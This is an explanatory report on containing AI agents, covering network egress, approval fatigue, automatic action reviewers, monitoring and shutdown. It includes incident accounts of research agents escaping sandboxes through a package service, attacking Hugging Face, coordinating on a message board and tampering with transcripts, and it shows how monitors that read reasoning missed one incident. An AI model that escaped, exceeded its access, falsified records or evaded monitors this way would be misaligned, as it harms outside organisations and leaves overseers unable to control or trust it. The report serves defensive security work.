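*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking internal addresses, administrative services and the addresses that issue cloud credentials unless the agent clearly needs them. It also says administrative services should always check who is calling, because an agent's requests come from inside the network. OpenAI's network proxy for Codex blocks private addresses by default, even when an approved hostname resolves to one. OpenAI says this check reduces but does not eliminate the risk of misleading name lookups, and recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network.

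The package mirror needs special care because developers tend to regard it as harmless. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that an agent in an internal GitLab test escaped its sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy on its approved list. Agents also escaped through a package service in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, the agents gained the network access of a service they were allowed to contact. OpenAI has since barred high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access.

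### The cost of denying access by default

Denying network access by default disrupts ordinary work. Package installations fail, programs return "host not allowed" errors, and the agent may rely on outdated documentation. In the survey of sandbox users described earlier, networking was one of the two most common complaints. A blocked agent may also look for a way around the restriction, as one did at OpenAI when its task depended on files it could not download.

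For packages, the best substitute is a mirror that holds only approved content. Staff or a separate system download and check each package, and the agent can read from the mirror but not write to it. A mirror that fetches whatever the agent requests from the internet saves staff time but is much less safe, because the agent can still reach the internet indirectly through it. In NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, a rule can also let the package manager contact the mirror while blocking the agent's other programs from doing so.

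Someone has to add new packages and security updates to an approved mirror promptly, or the agent will build with old and possibly vulnerable versions. An approved package may still be harmful. For the company server, these drawbacks seem acceptable because the same machine holds customer records and builds software for customers. A project with public code and no secrets could reasonably use a broader list.

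Stale information is easier to handle. The engineer can use cached search for general questions and give the agent copies of the documentation for the software versions the project uses. If the agent needs a live page, she can run a separate research session that has no access to customer data or company code, then pass the relevant facts to the main agent. The main agent should still treat those facts as untrusted, because a hostile page could have influenced the research session.

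The company can work out which destinations an agent needs before it blocks any. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that records an agent's connections in an audit mode before enforcing a policy. Audit mode does not prevent leaks, so the company should use it only with harmless data. The company should also review the record, since the agent may have connected to some destinations by mistake or because it followed a hostile instruction.

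Finally, the company has to confirm that the rules are active. According to GitLab, its agent sandbox needs certain permissions to start, and without them the agent's job can run unprotected with only a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, but GitLab cannot guarantee this for projects that supply their own container images. The engineer can check her own setup by trying to contact an unlisted address from inside the microVM, then testing each indirect path with harmless data.

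## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

The engineer's agent can still do damage with the access it keeps, however well the company isolates it and narrows its credentials. For example, an agent with permission to edit the login code can break it. A person or a second model can approve each action before it happens, a monitor can raise an alarm while the agent works, and somebody can shut the agent down. These controls can separate sensible uses of a permission from foolish ones. A rule that lets the agent write to a folder allows good and bad edits alike, but a reviewer who reads an edit may notice that it is bad.

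Approval, monitoring and shutdown reduce the harm an agent does inside its boundary, but they cannot replace the boundary, because they depend on a person or system noticing the problem in time. A file rule blocks every forbidden read, but a reviewer who tires after hundreds of requests may stop reading them. If an alarm goes off after a password has left the machine, it is too late to prevent the leak.

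### How carefully people read permission requests

Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, according to usage data. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that people paid less attention the more requests they saw, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%. Users aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, which suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at a single command. However, they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

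Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which part of their behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no stake in the code, so people may be more careful with their own systems. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

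Many users turn off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way can work while one person watches one agent, but it gets harder with longer commands and more agents.

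A sandbox reduces the number of decisions a user has to make. Anthropic reported that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, though it gave no sample size and the figure does not measure accidents. The reduction still matters for safety because the sandbox handles routine cases and leaves the user fewer requests to read.

### Letting a second model review the actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an automatic reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode relies on a model's judgement, unlike the fixed policy checks described earlier, which apply written rules.

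Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read and edit files inside the project folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This keeps the agent's justifications and the text of hostile web pages from directly influencing the classifier's decision, but it also means the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail such as a job number.

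The classifier's fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first pass flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user, or the process ends if no user is present. A separate scanner checks incoming material for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

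Anthropic lets edits in the project folder through because people can review them later in the version history. This reasoning is weaker on the company server because, if the build scripts are in that folder, an altered script could run before anyone reviews it.

The first three results below come from Anthropic's original evaluation and the last two from its August 2026 announcement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied the attacks in the last row.

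| Test | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 commands from the tester experiment | Dangerous actions missed | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | Dangerous actions missed | 7% |

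Anthropic often cites an 83% catch rate for overeager actions, which corresponds to the 17% miss rate in the table. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The classifier missed about nine of 52, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

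In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to overwrite its history. The first pass alone, which is stricter, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a separate stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

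In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). People refused only six that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. A person who reviews every command as inattentively as the testers did adds almost nothing to an automatic reviewer.

Results on prompt injection are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop. OpenAI's evidence is clearer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review in Codex cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

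Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, because the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the system. It also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment raises doubts about that advice, because people did poorly even at the start of a session. Asking for fewer approvals is probably not enough, and the person also needs the knowledge and information to judge each one.

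### Actions that still need a person

Human approval is most valuable for actions that can't be undone, cross the agent's boundary, or affect other people. Auto mode has stopped Anthropic's agents from taking all three kinds of action. One agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs. Another tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. A third needed only read access to billing records but tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

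At companies that use auto mode, some people still review actions that could affect live systems or reach other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages.

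The engineer could apply the same idea to the company server:

| Proposed action | Why it needs approval | What the approver has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a cloud backup | Nobody can undo it | Which backup, and whether another copy exists |
| Run a command outside the sandbox | It crosses the boundary | The whole command, and why the sandbox blocked it |
| Release a changed build script | It affects customers' computers | Every changed line |
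| Email a customer | It affects someone outside the company | The final text and the recipient |

Approval provides no protection when the approver does not understand the request, so Cowork does not rely on its users to judge commands. Anthropic gives the example of a short command that finds and deletes temporary files. A non-technical employee cannot reasonably judge whether the search pattern is right.

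An approver may need more than technical skill. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An engineer could understand that command and still not know whether the job belonged to a colleague. When an action affects another team, the approver should normally be on that team, or at least be able to look up who owns the target.

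### What a virtual machine hides from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors running programs and files for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that this software could not see inside the virtual machine where the agent runs. The virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, whatever the agent is doing. The isolation that protects the host from the agent's code therefore also prevents this software from monitoring the agent.

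Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, which the company acknowledges is different from live monitoring. The logs can help staff reconstruct what happened, but they cannot stop a data theft in progress. They may not reveal the theft either, because if hostile text has caused an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log records an ordinary, authorised request.

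For this reason Anthropic also inspects what tools return before the text enters the model's context, which adds some delay. A company can monitor the other points where data enters or leaves the virtual machine in the same way. A network proxy outside the machine can record every connection, and the order database can log every query. Neither record depends on the agent's account of its actions. But these records don't cover what the agent does inside the machine, such as altering a file that later leaves in a normal code change.

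The company could also install its security software inside the virtual machine. This restores much of the detail, but an agent that gains administrator rights there could disable the software or falsify its reports. The safest approach is to send each record, as it is created, to storage the agent cannot write to, and to raise an alarm if records suddenly stop arriving. Companies that cannot accept reduced visibility on staff computers may prefer to run the agent on a server they monitor closely.

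According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Better access to the virtual machine would therefore not fully solve the problem, because a monitor that sees every command can still lack the context to recognise a harmful one.

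### Stopping an agent

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. Before the agent starts, a company should decide who may stop it, how they do so and who may restart it. The person on duty needs the authority to stop it without first finding a manager, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a delay in stopping it. Restarting should be harder to authorize because by then there is time to investigate.

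A complete shutdown ends the agent's process, closes its network connections, revokes its credentials and removes anything that could restart it. If only the process ends, a stolen token still works from another computer, and a scheduled task may start the agent again. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so revocation may not take effect at once, though short token lifetimes limit the delay.

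Revocation is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access. If an agent shares an engineer's credentials, staff may hesitate to revoke them during an incident, because doing so would also lock out the engineer, whose help they may need.

Speed matters because damage builds up until the shutdown is complete. If an agent causes harm at a steady rate *r*, the total is roughly

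*D* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

where *t*₁ is the time to detect the problem, *t*₂ the time to decide and *t*₃ the time to stop the agent and revoke its access. Suppose the engineer's agent copies 50 customer records a second to an outside address. If detection takes ten minutes, the decision 30 and the shutdown five, it copies 135,000 records. A limit of one lookup a minute would reduce this to 45. The formula doesn't fit a single irreversible act, such as deleting every backup, which may be over before the first alert.

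OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model takes a misaligned or dangerous action. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI introduced the alerts after an incident in which its staff saw early signs weeks before the full response.

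The rule's main strength is that an agent is paused when the responder cannot tell what it is doing. Without the rule, the responder may keep investigating while the agent continues to run. But the half hour starts only when the responder is paged, so the rule does not address slow detection, and laboratories' internal monitoring has had gaps. Half an hour is also a long time for software. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can respond. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

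If a false alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, it can stop useful work or interrupt a database change halfway through. To limit this harm, a company can respond in steps. The monitoring system might block a single suspicious action, pause the session after repeated blocks, and immediately end the session and revoke its credentials after an attempt to switch off the monitor.

### The agencies' ten practices

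In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it adds that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US administration's term for AI.

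The names of the practices below are the agencies' own, and the examples for the first two practices come from the agencies' text. Most of the other examples come from *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by two lawyers in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Key practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Least privilege, single-use machines, a strict list of network destinations |
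| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness | Severity scores, drills, a way for outsiders to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Monitoring of the model, harness, host and network |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors to improve operational integrity | Logs the agent cannot alter, attack tests on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain, and analyze evidence | Time-stamped records, including the actions that controls rejected |
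| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming SI agent activity | Clean rebuilds, a replay of the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Timelines and transcripts for their responders |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Legally required reports, voluntary reports of near-misses |
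| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Public details, where appropriate |

The first practice covers much of what the company server lacks. It also includes building ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Organisations should test the controls before relying on them. They should use AI for those tests only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm a critical system.

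A shutdown policy should also cover failures of the controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists monitor outages and tampering among the events the agencies want such policies to address. If the monitor on the company server stopped working, the agent would have to stop too. This rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to monitoring and removes one advantage an agent might gain by disabling its monitor.

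The guidance centres on control incidents, the agencies' term for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so they do not qualify as the primary cause of a control incident. The company might have a control incident if the engineer's agent deleted orders because it misjudged its task, but it would have an ordinary security incident if the agent deleted them because of a sentence hidden in a bug report. The distinction may help investigators later, but it should not delay a shutdown, since the cause is often unknown when the first alert arrives.

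Another objection comes from an executive of the security company Mitiga, who argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identities and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses to act on other services. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair for a company in the engineer's position. The agencies do call for revoking the credentials an agent has accessed, but the company first has to know which ones those were. The best evidence may be in the logs of its cloud provider and its order database.

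## Containment in research use

Research use also needs strong containment, in some respects stronger than a product needs. Researchers who study, train or test an agent often switch off some of the controls described so far, and they have reasonable grounds to do so. But between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems.

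### The case for fewer safeguards

If an agent wrecks a research machine, the researchers can usually delete it and start another. The data on it is usually artificial, such as the files of an invented company, so a leak harms nobody. No customers depend on the machine, so an outage wastes little more than the researchers' time.

Safeguards can also spoil a measurement. Before a laboratory releases a model, it wants to know the most the model can do, so that it can decide what protections the product needs. If a product classifier blocks a test request to attack a program, the model scores zero, but the researchers don't learn whether it could have carried out the attack. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into programs through specified flaws, without the classifiers that stop its products from doing such work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world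 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same practice, in tests where the company's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

This argument is sound, but it justifies removing only the safeguards that change how the model performs the task. A firewall around the test or a monitor that only keeps records does not lower the score of a model that solves the task as intended. Training is a harder case because a model may learn to evade a monitor that affects its reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company adapted its monitor for training environments to avoid teaching models to evade it. Cutting off the internet can also make a test less realistic, and Anthropic wants laboratories to discuss how to weigh that loss against the risk of allowing access.

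The arguments from disposable machines and artificial data are weaker because they cover only the potential damage inside the machine. Anthropic now accepts that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it. Cybersecurity tests increase this threat because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Laboratories also run these tests many thousands of times, often on models whose abilities nobody knows yet.

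CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company tests agents that look for vulnerabilities and imitate attackers. Each harness runs in its own virtual machine, never on a staff workstation or a shared host. If the work involves anything resembling a production system, CrowdStrike uses a simulation instead. It recommends the same architecture for any agent that runs commands or calls tools on its own, including one that only builds software or writes reports.

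### How OpenAI's controls failed

OpenAI ran each of its research agents in a separate container and intended most of them to work alone, many without internet access. Because the agents still needed software packages, OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that could fetch packages from the internet for them. Many agents used the same credential for this service, and agents could see files that others left there, which made it a shared environment despite the separate containers.

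The controls failed over three months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote a file to the package service, the first known case | Limits on what agents could do with the service |
| May 12 | An agent left a message there asking others for a missing file | Separation between agents |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed such access around this time | Network restrictions, then escalation of the warning |
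| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of the service | Protection of the service, which relied on a shared credential |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, but on-call staff let the run continue | The decision to stop |
| July 4–7 | The service broke down, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests | Diagnosis of the wider problem |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | The repairs |
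| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Containment at OpenAI, then Hugging Face's own defences |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | Timely detection |

The best chance to prevent the break-in was probably on June 27, when responders traced the activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. But the responders advised that the run did not have to stop. A different team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access a month earlier, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

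The July 5 response therefore dealt with a compromised server rather than with agents escaping their restrictions. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. These repairs were sensible, but agents could still reach a shared service that had internet access. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were online again within about a day.

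On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's rules on outgoing traffic blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet indirectly, through the package service, which those rules allowed it to contact.

Once online, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. From July 11 to 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a newsletter post, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions. According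 to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The alert on July 19 was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's research systems. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and broke out of a container onto its host machine. Slow detection caused most of the overall delay, but the wait after the alert also gave the agents time to do serious damage.

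OpenAI's test machines were replaceable, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. OpenAI has also faced legal trouble even though its purpose was research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation.

### Impossible tasks and the message board

Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.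 Roughly 95% of those that did ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. An agent given such a task cannot succeed honestly, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. They were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Hard tasks and long runs tend to go together, so the figures do not separate the effect of an impossible goal from that of extra time to explore.

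Training probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed their environment when expected tools were missing or broken. Probing sometimes let them complete the task and earn a reward, which reinforced the behavior. A sandbox has to withstand this kind of behavior even when a test gives the agent no reason to leave.

Investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal solutions, and OpenAI likewise says they were searching for answers online. METR found that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the expected answers by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would reject answers that did not come from the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have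 improved their scores. If METR is right, better protection for the solutions would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

METR also found that agents had tampered with the records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained false output from some commands, although every case it found was a small experiment. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because METR found the false output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The tampering is another reason to keep independent records outside the sandbox.

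METR's report is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it has limits. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and warns that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted there. OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were outside the agreed scope, so the report does not independently test OpenAI's new controls.

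### Replaying the incident with product safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with a production harness and its standing instructions. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in its blog post but Codex in its technical report, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

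OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through two other safeguards. Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI's current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Running the same task under two set-ups helps show whether the harness and instructions affect behaviour, and here the effect seems large. This suggests the stripped-down research set-up made the incident more likely. But OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and "can fall" may describe the best case rather than the typical one. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would still have used it, and it took only one to start the board. Twelve agents would probably have achieved much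 less than 1,200, but the comparison does not show that the sandbox would have contained them.

Another weakness of replays is that the people who run them already know what happened. OpenAI used that knowledge to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. If its current system includes those improvements, its success on the July records is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Replays also cannot show how staff would respond. On June 27, staff received a real alert, identified the cause and let the agents continue.

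Researchers also cannot simply use every product safeguard in such tests. OpenAI says the classifiers in its products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. The harness, reviewer and monitors are easier to keep, but measured capability may still fall if the reviewer blocks actions or if instructions discourage risky behaviour. A laboratory can compare runs with and without these safeguards if the sandbox is strong enough for the riskier runs.

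### Tests that Anthropic left connected to the internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI laboratories. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not need to break out of the test environment.

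In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

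Anthropic found these incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to get online. The newsletter post that quoted Hugging Face's reconstruction mistook this figure for the number of times Claude had full internet access. Six of the runs, or about 0.004%, were involved in the three incidents. That percentage is not a reliable failure rate, since many of the runs may have given Claude no usable connection or no reason to look for one.

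The review also missed a case. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access. They included a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

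In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had said they believed everything was a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model generally continued to attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

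In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A rate of 30% is still far too high for the model's judgement to replace a closed network. Anthropic is also cautious about the improvement, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this test it was.

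When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three original incidents, the results depended on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitor that blocks actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviours |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

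The last result also matters for OpenAI, because its new system reads models' reasoning too. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led Anthropic's monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. A monitor that checks which addresses the agent contacts would not depend on the agent's claim that its environment is simulated.

### Similar incidents at Meta, Google and a government institute

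On August 5, Meta disclosed that a model had exploited a security vulnerability in an outside service during a test. According to The News, Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the environment and accidentally given the model internet access. Press reports citing unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape.

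Irregular's description is relevant to the cause, but it does not make the result harmless. If the sandbox is left open, a model can reach an outside company without a sophisticated attack. The case also shows how a shared supplier can spread one mistake to several laboratories. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta two days after the disclosure with concerns about its sandboxing, monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A laboratory needs answers on these points even when another company runs the test.

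Google knew about its three cases in July but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September. According to the report that Willison (2026) quotes, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real, and that it caused no harm. The model behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it had entered a protected system before it stopped.

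On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of failure. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Anthropic is studying this case separately. To prevent those actions, the institute would have needed narrower rules on which destinations the model could reach, or a monitor able to stop actions outside the test's scope. Checking that the network was closed would not have helped, because the access was intentional.

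### The October cases and the cut-off

In October, Anthropic disclosed that problems had also occurred outside cybersecurity tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact.

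An agent's small action during a test can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms. The police flagged the message as spam. Claude sent it on July 18, but Anthropic did not find it until September 28, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

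Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will remain until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also stopped using some public tests and moved others offline. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in testing, though this test also replayed known incidents.

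A model cut off from live websites in testing may behave unexpectedly when customers let it use them. Stored copies of websites can reproduce many tasks, including form submissions that go nowhere, but the copies have to work properly. In one October case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. If the network had blocked the real site, the test would have ended when the copy became unavailable.

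### OpenAI's redesign

After the incident, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research environment, removed the package service from it and began rebuilding the compromised systems. OpenAI now designs for the possibility that an agent may take over its own sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine. It requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

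The long-term network design applies one set of rules at the sandbox and a separate set at the surrounding cluster, so the cluster's rules should still restrict an agent that defeats the sandbox's. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop agents and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

A second layer helps only if the two can fail separately. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that an agent gets through each layer, and let *s* be the chance that it gets out through a service that both layers allow. If the three are independent, the chance of an escape is

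*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂

Suppose each layer fails once in 100 attempts. Without the shared service, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If an agent can get out through the service once in 50 attempts, the chance of escape rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2%. Until somebody closes that path, adding the second layer only lowers the chance of escape from about 3% to about 2%.

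For this reason, the ban on indirect internet access is probably the most important part of the redesign. High-risk jobs may get internet content only from a service that holds cached copies, and only when the work requires it. Other research jobs may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves each case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can reach. The cache service needs the same scrutiny, because agents now have more reason to attack it than any other shared service.

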